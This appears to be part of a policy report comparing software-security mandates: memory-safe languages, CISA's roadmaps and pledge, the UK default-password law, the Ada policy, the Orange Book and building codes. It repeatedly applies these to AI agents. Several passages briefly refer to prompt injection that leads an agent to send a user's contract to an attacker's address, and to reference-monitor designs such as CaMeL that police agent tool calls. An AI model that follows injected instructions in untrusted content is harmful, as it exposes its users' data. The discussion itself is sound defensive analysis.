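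This is a buffer overflow. Attackers often try to overwrite something more valuable than a flag, such as the record of where the program should continue after its current step. By changing that record, they can make the program run instructions of their choosing. Reading past the end of a buffer is dangerous too. In the Heartbleed flaw, discovered in 2014, servers sent strangers whatever lay in memory beyond the data they had asked for. *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (Fozi, 2025) reports that thieves obtained millions of hospital patient records as a result.

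A use-after-free error occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Suppose the email program keeps each open message in a block of memory, and its preview pane stores the block's address. When the user deletes the message, the program frees the block for other uses, but the preview pane keeps the old address. If the stranger's next message is stored in the same block, the preview pane treats the stranger's bytes as its own data, which may include the location of the next instruction to run.

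### How a safe language prevents them

Memory-safe languages check a program both at compile time, when a compiler translates it into a form the computer can run, and at runtime, while it runs. The US National Security Agency's *Software Memory Safety* (2023, first issued in 2022) lists Python, Java, C#, Go, Swift, Rust and Ada among these languages.

To prevent overflows, the language tracks each buffer's length and checks every access against it. When the email program tries to write the ninth byte, the check fails and the program stops with an error. The stranger may still be able to crash the program, but can't change the flag.

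Languages deal with use-after-free errors in two main ways. Java, Python and Go have a garbage collector, which frees a block only when nothing in the program still refers to it. The preview pane still refers to the deleted message, so the block is not freed. Rust's compiler instead requires that each piece of data have one owner and that no reference to the data outlast it. The compiler would reject the email program because the preview pane could use the message after its deletion. Since Rust needs no garbage collector, it is practical for operating systems and other software where a collector's pauses and overhead are unwelcome.

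All these languages let programmers bypass some safety checks. An operating system has to control hardware directly and call older code in C, and the compiler can't verify that either is safe. In Rust, the programmer puts such operations inside a block marked "unsafe". The compiler allows a few extra operations there, such as following a raw memory address, and leaves the programmer responsible for their safety. Most of its other checks still apply. The NSA notes that such markers weaken the language's protection but also show reviewers where to look. Programs in memory-safe languages can also call C libraries and inherit their errors.

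*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of Rust code is inside unsafe blocks. Vander Stoep, who works on Google's Android operating system, considers a ban on unsafe code unworkable for an operating system. In 2025 the Android team found a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code, in a component called CrabbyAVIF, shortly before it would have reached the public. Attackers could not have exploited it, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, areas where any access crashes the program. The team treats such defences as necessary even for Rust.

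### Google's evidence from Android

The NSA cites a Microsoft finding that memory errors caused 70% of the company's vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018, and a similar figure for Google's Chrome browser. These figures show the size of the problem, but not whether changing languages would fix it. The best evidence on that comes from Android, where Google began adding Rust alongside C and C++ several years ago.

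Memory errors accounted for less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, the lowest share yet. A share can fall because other flaws become more common, so the absolute number matters more. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. The 2025 share covers Google's own code and open-source code from outsiders, in five languages. Google published that figure before the year ended but expected it to change little.

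Vander Stoep also compares flaws per line. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which the team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, the CrabbyAVIF overflow, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million lines.

One flaw is a very small sample. If flaws occur at random at a constant rate, one flaw in 5 million lines is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million. Even that would be roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

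Other differences might explain part of these results. Google's engineers chose which components to write in Rust rather than assigning languages at random. Researchers and attackers have also had decades to look for flaws in C and C++ code, and much less time to search the Rust code. Better testing and defences such as guard pages may also have contributed to the fall in Android's total since 2019. And Google can afford training and expert reviewers that a small software company can't. The figures are strong evidence that Rust prevents memory errors, but they don't show that every company would get the same results.

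The age of the code also affects the comparison, in Rust's disadvantage. Google (2024) reports that most vulnerabilities lie in new or recently changed code, because developers gradually find and fix those in older code. It models this with an exponential curve. If *D*(0) is the number of flaws per line in new code and *λ* is the average lifetime of a flaw in years, then code of age *t* has

*D*(*t*) = *D*(0) × e^(−*t*/*λ*)

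Google calculates that five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code if flaw lifetimes are taken from a large academic study, and 7.4 times fewer if they are taken from Android and Chromium. These ratios correspond to average flaw lifetimes of about 4.1 and 2.5 years.

If the model is right, a company can get much of the benefit by writing only new components in a safe language, because the flaws in its old code dwindle as people find and fix them. Google took this approach with Android. By 2025, its engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++, after subtracting deleted lines, but Android still contained a great deal of C++.

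Rust also seems to have saved the engineers time. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of Google developers. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes and spent about 25% less time in review. The team undid medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often as C++ changes of that size. Developers who choose Rust may differ from those who don't, but there is little sign that Rust made them less productive. An agent developer who adopts a strict architecture such as CaMeL may have to accept a less useful product, a tradeoff that Android's developers apparently did not face.

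Memory-safe languages do not prevent many other kinds of flaws. Injection flaws, in which a program treats an outsider's text as a command, can occur as easily in Rust as in C. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses, ranked the types behind flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In its 2025 list, injection flaws rank first, seventh and tenth, and memory errors rank second, third and ninth.

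### What governments asked software makers to do

In 2022 the NSA advised organisations to use a memory-safe language "when possible", but warned that its safety checks can slow programs down and that experienced programmers need time to learn a new language. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the case to software companies more forcefully, arguing that other defences need constant upkeep, while code in a memory-safe language stays memory-safe with no further work.

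CISA also wanted companies to commit publicly. In December 2023, CISA and NSA published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, a guide for executives. According to CISA, a roadmap should detail how the manufacturer will change its development process to dramatically reduce and eventually eliminate memory errors. This resembled a management-based rule, since each company would write its own plan, but no law required one.

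The White House added its support in February 2024 with *Back to the Building Blocks*, a report by the Office of the National Cyber Director. The office recommended memory-safe languages to remove a class of flaws at the source. It also discussed safer hardware and mathematical proofs of correctness, which could help with systems such as spacecraft, where the available safe languages had little track record.

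In October 2024, CISA and the FBI published a list of "bad practices" for products used in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. One was having no published memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026 for an existing product written in a memory-unsafe language. Another was starting a new product line in such a language when a memory-safe alternative was readily available.

The agencies revised the list after receiving 78 public comments. CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) asks for roadmaps "by the end of 2025", which is in effect the same deadline. It exempts products whose makers have announced that support will end before 2030. It asks manufacturers to start with the riskiest code, such as code that faces a network or handles encryption, and to make a reasonable effort to follow their plans. The agencies call these practices dangerous to national security,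 but the document is non-binding.

The same list covers SQL injection, which is more similar to prompt injection. A website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, and the visitor types something that changes the command. CISA and the FBI recommend parametrised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent, so designs such as CaMeL enforce the separation outside the model.

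In June 2025, the NSA and CISA published *Memory Safe Languages: Reducing Vulnerabilities in Modern Software Development*, a guide with a more accommodating tone. NSA (2025) stressed that companies need not rewrite all their existing code, and that the guide also explains how to make other languages safer where switching isn't practical. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* (2025) quotes the agencies' advice to recognise where other languages "remain practical necessities". Older systems and third-party libraries are among the difficult cases.

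### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA's memory-safety work was part of Secure by Design, a campaign it began in April 2023 to make software companies take more responsibility for their customers' security. In May 2024 it launched a voluntary pledge for makers of business software. Signers agreed to work towards seven goals within a year:

- wider use of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password
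- fewer default passwords
- fewer vulnerabilities of at least one whole class
- more customers installing security patches
- a public policy on how outsiders can report flaws
- fuller public records of the flaws in their products
- better evidence for customers investigating a break-in

The pledge does not commit anyone to a memory-safe language. A signer can meet the third goal by working on SQL injection, without changing its C++ code. Most of the goals are for a company to show progress, often on a measure it chooses.

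According to Cybersecurity Dive, more than 250 companies had signed the pledge by the time the campaign's two leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left the government in 2025. CISA had wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives resisted. Some companies complained that the agency was trying to regulate software security without the authority to do so. In March 2025 the trade group BSA asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name the campaign.

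Several companies have described what they did under the pledge, but it is hard to tell how much the pledge itself achieved. Companies that were already improving had the most reason to sign, and signatories' reports use different measures. A fair test would compare similar companies that did and did not sign, using the same measures before and after the pledge.

### After the roadmap date

The roadmap deadline passed with little public reporting on who had met it. tamnd (2026) counts about 300 signers of the pledge and describes compliance with the deadline as voluntary and inconsistent, though the source is weak, a set of personal notes from May 2026. By then, Cloudflare, Fortinet and BeyondTrust had published progress reports that mention memory-safety roadmaps, but CISA had not issued a scorecard showing which companies had published a roadmap.

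The agency still promotes the underlying idea. In its August 2026 review of vulnerabilities from the previous two fiscal years, it again urged software makers to eliminate common classes of flaw and publish roadmaps for the rest. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) points out that CISA did not address why years of voluntary pledges had achieved less than hoped. To change companies' incentives, CISA mainly suggests that customers make security a condition of their contracts.

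The government has meanwhile lost some of its ability to apply pressure. In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring federal agencies to collect security attestations from software suppliers, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026) reports that CISA was still recovering from major workforce cuts when it released the plan in October.

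Zabierek and Lord now work on the problem from outside. In November, their *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026) announced a nonprofit that will measure the state of software security and try to change the incentives behind it. They argue that the software industry rewards speed to market over customers' safety. If so, a voluntary pledge was likely to have the least effect on the companies that most needed to change.

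### The UK's ban on default passwords

Britain passed a law to address a much narrower problem. Manufacturers of cameras, routers and other connected devices used to ship thousands of units with the same password, such as "admin", and many owners never changed it. In 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to try a short list of such passwords on devices across the internet. They took over hundreds of thousands of devices and used them to knock major websites offline.

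Since 29 April 2024, regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have required that each password on a consumer connected device be either unique to that device or set by its user. Manufacturers can't use passwords that count upwards from one unit to the next. They must also tell the public how to report security flaws and how long the device will receive updates, and each product needs a statement of compliance. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules and can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

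CISA and the FBI recommend nearly the same two remedies in their list of bad practices: a random password for each unit, or one that the user creates during installation. A company that uses neither remedy can face a large fine in Britain but breaks no federal rule in the United States.

The password rule was a good candidate for legislation. Compliance costs little because manufacturers do not have to redesign their products or replace old code, and an inspector can often detect a violation by buying two units and comparing them. But the rule improves security much less than switching to a memory-safe language would, because a camera with a unique password can still have a buffer overflow that lets an attacker in without the password.

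For agents, the closest equivalent would be a ban on one easily recognised configuration. A regulator might prohibit an assistant from sending files to an address that appears only in untrusted content, unless the user confirms it. This rule would have prevented the theft of the manager's contract, but a regulator couldn't check compliance just by buying two copies of the product.

### Rewriting old code

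The cost of replacing existing software is the main reason governments have not required memory-safe languages. Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++ and, according to Fozi, considers rewriting all of it "impractical". C and C++ also remain faster for some purposes. Stuart Madnick, an MIT professor, told Fozi that this speed advantage matters less than it used to for many applications, but still matters in some defence systems and in programs that need enormous computing power, including some AI models.

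AI could make it more practical to replace old code by translating it automatically. In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called TRACTOR to convert C into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. Earlier translators could produce working Rust, but they copied the C program's structure so closely that much of the result had to go in unsafe blocks. A good translator has to work out which part of the program owns each piece of memory, which C programmers rarely write down. Language models can infer much of this from the surrounding code. If a model makes an ownership mistake in safe code, Rust's compiler rejects the code and the model can try again.

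The compiler does not check whether the new program does the same thing as the old one. Developers need thorough tests for that, which old software often lacks. Other programs may depend on the old program's undocumented behavior, and software for aircraft or medical devices may need new approval after a rewrite. AI translation therefore saves more work in writing the new code than in proving that it is a safe replacement. Coding agents have improved a great deal since TRACTOR began, and they can also write tests, so both tasks are probably getting easier.

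AI also makes it riskier to leave old code alone. Zabierek and Lord observe that AI tools are now finding years-old flaws in released software, many of them in classes that were well known 20 years ago. Google's estimate that flaws become less common over several years reflects how quickly people found them in the past. If attackers can search old code faster than its owners can fix it, there is a stronger case for rewriting the most exposed parts.

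### Judging a memory-safety mandate

A law requiring memory-safe languages would be feasible for most new software. Suitable languages exist, and Google's experience suggests that they don't have to slow development. The law would have to allow unsafe blocks and exempt code where speed or hardware leaves no good alternative. Requiring companies to replace all existing C and C++ within a few years would not be feasible, even with AI translation. CISA's approach of safe languages for new products and a plan for the riskiest old components is closer to what companies could manage.

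Anyone with the source code can check compliance fairly easily. An inspector can see which language each file uses and search for unsafe blocks, and the compiler has already applied the language's rules to the rest. Someone with only the finished program would find this much harder, and would also have to trace the libraries it calls. A company's roadmap is easy to find, but inspectors could easily disagree about whether the company has made a "reasonable effort" to follow it, or whether a safe language was "readily available" when it started a product.

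The protection also works against more capable attackers. A bounds check blocks access past the end of a buffer whether a person or an AI found the flaw. Attackers may turn to injection and other errors instead, so the rule would gradually cover a smaller share of successful attacks, but it would still prevent those it was meant to prevent. Legislators could keep the rule from becoming outdated by requiring memory safety and leaving the choice of language open.

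Limits that software enforces outside an agent's model can be as robust as memory safety, but setting them requires knowing what the user wants. A memory-safe language can forbid writing past the end of a buffer because that is an error in every program. Sending a contract to a new address may be theft or exactly what the manager asked for, so someone has to write a policy that distinguishes the two.

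## Two earlier US mandates: the Ada language and the Orange Book

In the 1980s, decades before US agencies began urging software makers to adopt memory-safe languages, the Department of Defense required its projects to write most new software in a single programming language, Ada. It also published security criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, that prescribed the internal structure of the most secure computer systems. The engineering behind both was sound, and parts of both survive, but the department dropped the Ada requirement in 1997, and an international scheme replaced the Orange Book a few years later.

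### Why the Pentagon wanted one language

Between 1968 and 1973, the cost of the Defense Department's computer systems rose by 51%, even though hardware was becoming much cheaper. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review the Pentagon requested, traces part of the problem to the number of programming languages in use, which a widely cited estimate put at 450 or more. Each language needed its own compiler and tools, which were rarely good because so few people used them. Programmers could not easily move between projects, and often only the company that had written a system could maintain it.

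The department found no existing language adequate for the computers built into weapons, so it held a design competition. In 1979 it chose the entry from a team led by Jean Ichbiah at the computer company Cii-Honeywell Bull. Ada, like other memory-safe languages, catches many mistakes that C lets through. For example, a programmer can define altitude and speed as different types of number, and the compiler will reject any program that adds one to the other.

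### The directive, the statute and the waivers

The Department of Defense first required Ada for new mission-critical software in 1983, but most contracts still went to projects in other languages. Its broader directive, *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987), made Ada the "single, common" language for weapons, intelligence, and command and control. Other projects had to use Ada unless another approved language would cost less over the system's lifetime. The approved list had nine other entries, including COBOL and Fortran but not C.

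The directive let older systems keep their language until an upgrade replaced more than a third of the software. Projects could also buy off-the-shelf products written in any language if the department did not modify or maintain them. Anyone else who wanted to depart from the policy needed a waiver, which covered only one system or subsystem and required an analysis of lifetime costs and risks.

Congress then wrote the policy into law. Its committees believed too many systems still used other languages, according to *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. A clause in the 1990 defence appropriations act required Ada for all the department's software after 1 June 1991, "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. In *Air Force's Interpretation of Ada "Cost Effective Policy"*, the Air Force told its commanders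 to treat those words as an exception, not the norm. The auditors also found that the military services' waiver rules differed. Some required a waiver for any code in another language, and others only when such code exceeded a set share of the total.

Many projects ignored the requirement. The National Research Council learned of only 31 waivers since 1992, although the services granted most requests. Yet in 1994 only 33% of the mission-critical code written in conventional high-level languages was in Ada, and 22% was in C, which the department had never approved. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) notes that no Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who used other languages without a waiver.

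The rule also harmed some projects that obeyed it. Managers feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them, so some used Ada where it was not cost-effective. Others rejected good tools for building graphical interfaces because the tools did not produce Ada code. The officials who granted waivers could handle the few requests they received, but the Council concluded that they lacked the expertise to review as many as full compliance would have produced.

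### Ada's effect on quality and cost

The Council's committee gathered several comparisons of defects per 1,000 lines of code.

| Type of software | Ada | C | C++ | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | 0.10 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Embedded weapon systems | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | – |
| Military information systems | 3.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | – |
| NASA flight engineering | 2.10 | – | – | 4.80 |

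The figures for compilers come from the most careful study, Stephen Zeigler's analysis of a project with more than a million lines in each language. The same feature took about 16% more lines in Ada than in C. After allowing for this, the National Research Council calculated that C had 5.9 times as many defects per feature as Ada and cost 1.37 times as much. But the programmers were unusually capable and experienced, so other teams might not see the same difference. The figures for military software come from private data that outsiders could not check.

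NASA's projects help separate the effects of Ada itself from those of the programming habits that came with it. Ada initially seemed to save money because its programmers reused more code. When Fortran teams reused more code too, they saved about as much, but Ada's defect rate remained less than half of Fortran's. Boeing, which used Ada for 70% of the code developed for its 777 airliner, found no correlation between a system's language and its number of problems.

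The committee, which included representatives of two firms that sold Ada products, concluded that software written in Ada was more reliable and had fewer defects. It found the evidence too weak to show that Ada was cheaper. It also judged that a programming language matters less than a good software architecture, a mature development process and a thorough understanding of what the software has to do.

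The Defense Department itself had collected little evidence. GAO's *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989) identified about $390 million in spending to support Ada but no demonstrated savings. The department also lacked a complete list of projects that used the language. It first named 123, and another 76 turned up within months.

### Why the Pentagon dropped the requirement

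The National Research Council described the first Ada compilers as "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive", and good ones took several years to appear after the language's debut in 1980. Many organisations tried Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and never looked at it again. By 1997, Ada compilers were as good as those for other languages, and one was free, so immature tools can explain the slow start but not the decision to end the requirement.

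Ada's small market did more lasting damage. Ada accounted for about 2% of computer applications in the United States, and fewer than 5% of professional programmers used it. Only six of the country's 53 leading computer science departments taught it. Toolmakers had little reason to prioritize Ada, so new processors usually got a C compiler first, then a C++ compiler, and often an Ada compiler last. Defence programmers who worried about layoffs had reason to learn a language that commercial employers wanted.

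Commercial technology also changed faster than the policy. When the Pentagon designed Ada, it commissioned most of its software from scratch. By the 1990s it could buy databases, networking software and graphical interfaces, mostly written in other languages. An Ada program could use these products only through an Ada interface, which often cost extra and arrived months or years after the C version. This was probably the decisive problem, because it made the rule expensive and slow to follow even for managers who wanted to comply. Stricter control of waivers would have increased Ada's use but also made payroll and logistics systems more expensive.

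The Pentagon's Ada office defended the policy in answers on Ada Home (1997), a website for Ada users. It said the policy had never required Ada where the language made no engineering sense, because waivers existed for those cases. That was true of the written policy, but many managers did not believe they could safely use the waiver process.

The National Research Council committee proposed a compromise in which the department would keep the requirement for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, where few commercial products existed and reliability mattered most. It also said the department should either spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and training or drop the requirement entirely. At the time, the department was planning to cut its support for the language to almost nothing.

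In *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, Assistant Secretary Emmett Paige (1997) went further than the committee and ended the requirement for all software, including software for weapons. Projects would instead choose a language by weighing lifetime cost, risk and compatibility with other systems, with Ada among the candidates. This in effect replaced a design standard with a management-based rule. Some Ada vendors feared for their business, but an executive at Rational Software, one of the largest vendors, told the journalist John Keller that the change might help by reducing engineers' hostility to a language forced on them.

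Ada survived in the fields that suited it, such as aircraft, air traffic control, railway signalling and spacecraft. Nvidia uses SPARK, a version of Ada designed for mathematical proof, in some security-critical firmware. Developers now choose Ada because they value reliability enough to accept the drawbacks of using it.

### The reference monitor and mandatory access control

The Orange Book grew out of a problem with shared computers. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo but sometimes flew secret missions. Around 1970 it wanted to keep both kinds of records on the same mainframes and let staff without security clearance use those machines. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) writes that an expert panel responded in 1972 with the idea of a reference monitor. Lipner had reviewed drafts of the Orange Book's criteria and worked for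 Digital Equipment, a computer maker.

A reference monitor checks every attempt to access data against a security policy. Other software must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small and simple enough to analyse and test completely. The rest of the system can then contain mistakes, or even malicious programs, without exposing the data. CaMeL's interpreter similarly checks each of an AI agent's tool calls against a policy.

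The policy in this case was mandatory access control. On most computers, the owner of a file decides who else may read it. Under mandatory access control, the system enforces labels that the owner can't override. Each file and each running program has a level *L*, such as Secret or Top Secret, and a set of categories *C*, such as particular projects. The Orange Book let a program *s* read a file *f* only if

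*L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*f*) and *C*(*s*) ⊇ *C*(*f*)

and write to it only if

*L*(*s*) ≤ *L*(*f*) and *C*(*s*) ⊆ *C*(*f*)

The rule for writing protects secrets from programs that their users wrongly trust. Suppose an officer with Secret clearance runs a map program that contains hidden malicious code. The code can read the officer's Secret plans, but the system doesn't have to detect the code to stop it from copying the plans into an unclassified file for a spy to collect.

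The military also had a great advantage over the makers of AI agents because it already classified documents and cleared people to read them, so nobody had to invent a policy. Even so, in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military email, the rules made the system almost unusable. Developers could exempt "trusted" programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the guarantee.

### The classes from D to A1

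In the late 1970s, the Pentagon stopped trying to build its own secure operating systems and decided to evaluate commercial ones. It set up an evaluation centre within the National Security Agency in 1981 and published the Orange Book in 1983. The revised edition, *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), required the department to use the criteria when evaluating systems that handled classified or other sensitive information. Vendors who did not want a rating could ignore the criteria.

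The Orange Book ranked systems in seven classes, and each class included all the requirements of the one below it. The evaluation counts below come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of some products.

| Class | Main requirements added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | – |
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual accountability, audit records, no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
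| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | Modular structure, least privilege, a formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A full reference monitor with minimal complexity | 5 |
| A1 | Formal specification and verification of the design | 4 |

Up to B1, the criteria mainly concerned features. An evaluator could check many of them by logging in, trying to open a forbidden file and seeing whether the system recorded the attempt. From B2 upwards, the criteria also prescribed structure. Developers had to divide the trusted part of the system into "well-defined largely independent modules", separate the elements critical to protection from the rest, and give each module the least privilege. At B3 they also had to arrange the trusted part in layers, minimise its complexity and remove anything not needed for protection. A regulator might write similar design standards for AI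 agents.

No structure could prevent every leak. A program with access to secrets might signal to another program by filling and emptying a shared disk in a pattern. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) says that eliminating such covert channels was infeasible in practice. For systems rated B2 or higher, developers therefore had to search for the channels and estimate how much data each could carry.

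### Disputes and delays

The Orange Book expected vendors to start at C2, add labels to reach B1 and then build the more secure systems. This plan ran into trouble with the first results in 1984, when evaluators rated IBM's RACF C1, although an early draft had cited it as an example of C2. Lipner reports that discussion at the time centred on whether new files could contain data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that preventing this would slow the system too much.

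Vendors and evaluators later argued over what the criteria meant, including which parts of a system counted as "named objects" and so needed access controls. Evaluators demanded design documents even for C2 products, and vendors paid people to write them after the fact, with no benefit to the developers. An online forum on interpreting the criteria gathered more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

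Unusual designs caused particular difficulty. One vendor used a separate computer only for administration, with no untrusted users or programs that could attack it. The evaluators still required its trusted software to be isolated from the rest, as it would be on a shared machine.

The centre completed only 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990. Each rating applied to a particular version of a product, so a long evaluation could take up much of the time that version was on sale. Windows NT 4.0 came out in 1996 but did not receive a C2 rating until December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale. A government buyer who insisted on rated products might therefore have to buy old versions.

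### "C2 by '92" and the cancelled VAX kernel

Because there were few evaluated products to buy, the government set a more modest goal. A 1987 policy, promoted under the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations across all classes increased, with 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, and agencies found it hard to buy a commercial one that had not undergone a C2 evaluation.

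By contrast, some vendors abandoned products aimed at the more secure classes. Digital Equipment spent years developing a security kernel for its VAX computers, a small trusted layer that ran ordinary operating systems in separate virtual machines. The company aimed for A1 but cancelled the project in 1990 because it thought the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a security consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

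Lipner attributes the shortage of such systems largely to weak demand, and experience with C2 supports this. Vendors put up with slow evaluations when government sales depended on them. But "C2 by '92" did not require agencies to buy anything better than C2, and commercial customers did not want mandatory access control. Delay and expense still mattered, because a vendor of an A1 system had to recover the cost of more demanding work from fewer buyers. Waivers played little part, because the government had set its general requirement low enough for ordinary products to meet.

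Technology had also changed. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the criteria drew on the best-proven principles of the time but explicitly addressed standalone computers. By the 1990s, offices were networking their computers and exchanging email. The government published interpretations for networks and databases, but the Orange Book was still based on a single machine with clear boundaries.

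### The Common Criteria and what survived

European countries had meanwhile written their own criteria, so vendors often had to undergo two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s, the Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and the European criteria. Countries that join agree to recognise one another's evaluations. The Common Criteria also let buyers specify a product's security features separately from how thoroughly it is evaluated, whereas the Orange Book bundled the two. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a 2013 retrospective, describes those bundles as well thought out but suited to only some products.

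The new scheme kept the heavy documentation at first, and researchers soon showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. In 2014 the US authorities running the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. They switched to narrow tests of specific features, and so, thirty years after the first Orange Book ratings, the government had largely stopped examining how vendors structured their operating systems.

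Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good and calls mandatory access control a blind alley. The Orange Book did encourage vendors to add features such as access controls and audit records, which are now standard, though they might have done so anyway. His verdict on mandatory access control now looks too harsh. Android has enforced a form of it throughout the system since 2014, using SELinux, software that originated at the National Security Agency. Android uses SELinux mainly to limit what each program can access, and doesn't ask users to classify their files.

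The ideas behind the higher classes also survive in separation kernels, small operating system cores that divide a computer into compartments and let data pass only through approved channels. The F-35 fighter uses one, Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B. In 2009, researchers proved that the code of another small kernel, seL4, matched its specification, a kind of proof the Orange Book had left for a future class beyond A1.

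### Judging the two mandates

Ada was feasible for weapons once good compilers existed, but it was a poor choice for office software that the Defense Department could buy ready-made. Vendors proved able to build systems that met the Orange Book's B2, B3 and A1 ratings but did not show that they could sell enough of them. Both mandates relied on the government's own purchases, and its share of the computer market was shrinking. A law that covered every seller of AI agents would not depend on government demand, but it would still impose the kind of costs that buyers had refused to pay. A waiver system would also need enough experts to judge the requests.

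Anyone with the source code could see whether a project used Ada, but this achieved little because the Pentagon didn't keep a list of Ada projects or act against those that broke the rule. The Orange Book's evaluators did examine products closely, but they and the vendors often disagreed about what the criteria required. Inspectors of AI agents could face similar arguments over which components count as trusted.

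The technical protections lasted better than the rules. Ada's checks still catch the errors they were designed for, and a reference monitor is still a good way to contain software that nobody fully trusts. But the Ada policy suited a time when the Pentagon commissioned most of its own software, and the Orange Book suited standalone machines. The Pentagon could have made both rules more durable by limiting the Ada requirement to weapons sooner and by defining the reference monitor's function without assuming a single computer, though neither change would have created more buyers for A1 systems.

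## Building codes: prescribed methods against required results

Building codes apply to almost everyone who puts up a building, whereas the Ada policy and the Orange Book mainly affected the US military and its suppliers. Regulators have written building codes both as design standards, which the building trade calls prescriptive codes, and as performance standards. New Zealand and England moved from prescriptive codes towards performance standards in the late twentieth century, and each later had a disaster that made people question the change.

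### From model code to finished building

In the United States, private organisations write most of the text of building codes. The best known is the International Code Council (ICC), a nonprofit association that publishes the International Building Code. Regulators use these model codes as the basis for their own rules, as the National Insulation Association's *Rethinking Compliance Verification* explains. A model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, often with local changes.

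A developer who wants to build a block of flats submits plans to the local building department. If the plans comply with the adopted code, the department issues a permit. Inspectors then visit at fixed stages so they can check the framing and wiring before plasterboard covers them. Residents can't move in until the building passes a final inspection.

The ICC publishes a new edition every three years. Anyone can propose a change, committees hold public hearings, and government officials cast the final votes. For example, one proposal would help fire and building officials work together in emergencies (ICC, 2023). States and cities adopt new editions on their own timetables, so neighbouring towns may enforce versions published years apart. Existing buildings can usually stay as they are until someone alters them.

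### One fire rule in two forms

Fire resistance is the length of time a wall, floor or door withstands heat in a standard test before it lets flames through, stops insulating or, if it is load-bearing, can no longer hold up a test load.

England's building rules on hidden cavities combine a performance rule, which sets a required result, with prescriptive guidance on how to achieve it. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), the final report of the public inquiry into a fatal fire in London, sets out both. The law requires a building's design and construction to inhibit "the unseen spread of fire and smoke within concealed spaces", without specifying a method or a level of fire resistance. Under the official guidance, builders should close the cavity in an outer wall at its top, around doors and windows, and wherever the wall meets a floor or wall that divides the building into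 fire compartments, using barriers with at least 30 minutes' fire resistance.

An inspector can use a drawing and the barrier's test certificate to check whether a wall follows the guidance. To check the legal requirement directly, the inspector has to judge how fire would move through that particular wall. The guidance combines a prescribed method with a required result, since it specifies where the barriers go but lets builders use any barrier that lasts 30 minutes.

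The National Insulation Association describes a third form, the outcome-based requirement, which officials check after people have moved in. For example, a city might limit the energy a building uses in its first year and read the meter at the end.

### The equivalence clause

Prescriptive building codes in the United States can allow alternatives to what they prescribe. SBCA's *Alternative materials* reproduces a clause of the 2015 International Building Code that requires the local building official to approve an unlisted material or method if it satisfies the code's intent and is "not less than the equivalent" of what the code prescribes. The McMinnville Municipal Code has a similar clause, *Alternate materials, methods of design and methods of construction*, under which the official compares the alternative with the prescribed method in suitability, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance,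 durability, safety and sanitation.

A builder who uses the equivalence clause has to offer the same protection by another method, whereas the waivers in the Ada policy let a project depart from the rule if another language would cost less. The County of Monterey's *Request For Alternate Material, Design Or Method* describes the clause as a way to approve "innovative ideas or technological advances" that the code doesn't specifically regulate. Whole types of building have depended on it. Shopping malls counted as alternative designs until 1982, according to Thornburg Code Services (2024) in training material for building officials in Montana.

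The clause puts a heavy burden on the official, who must also approve the test procedure if no recognised standard exists for a new product. *Construction referees* (Ellis, 2018) compares this to asking a referee to write the rules of the game. A small town's building department may have nobody qualified to judge a test procedure, and its decision doesn't bind other towns.

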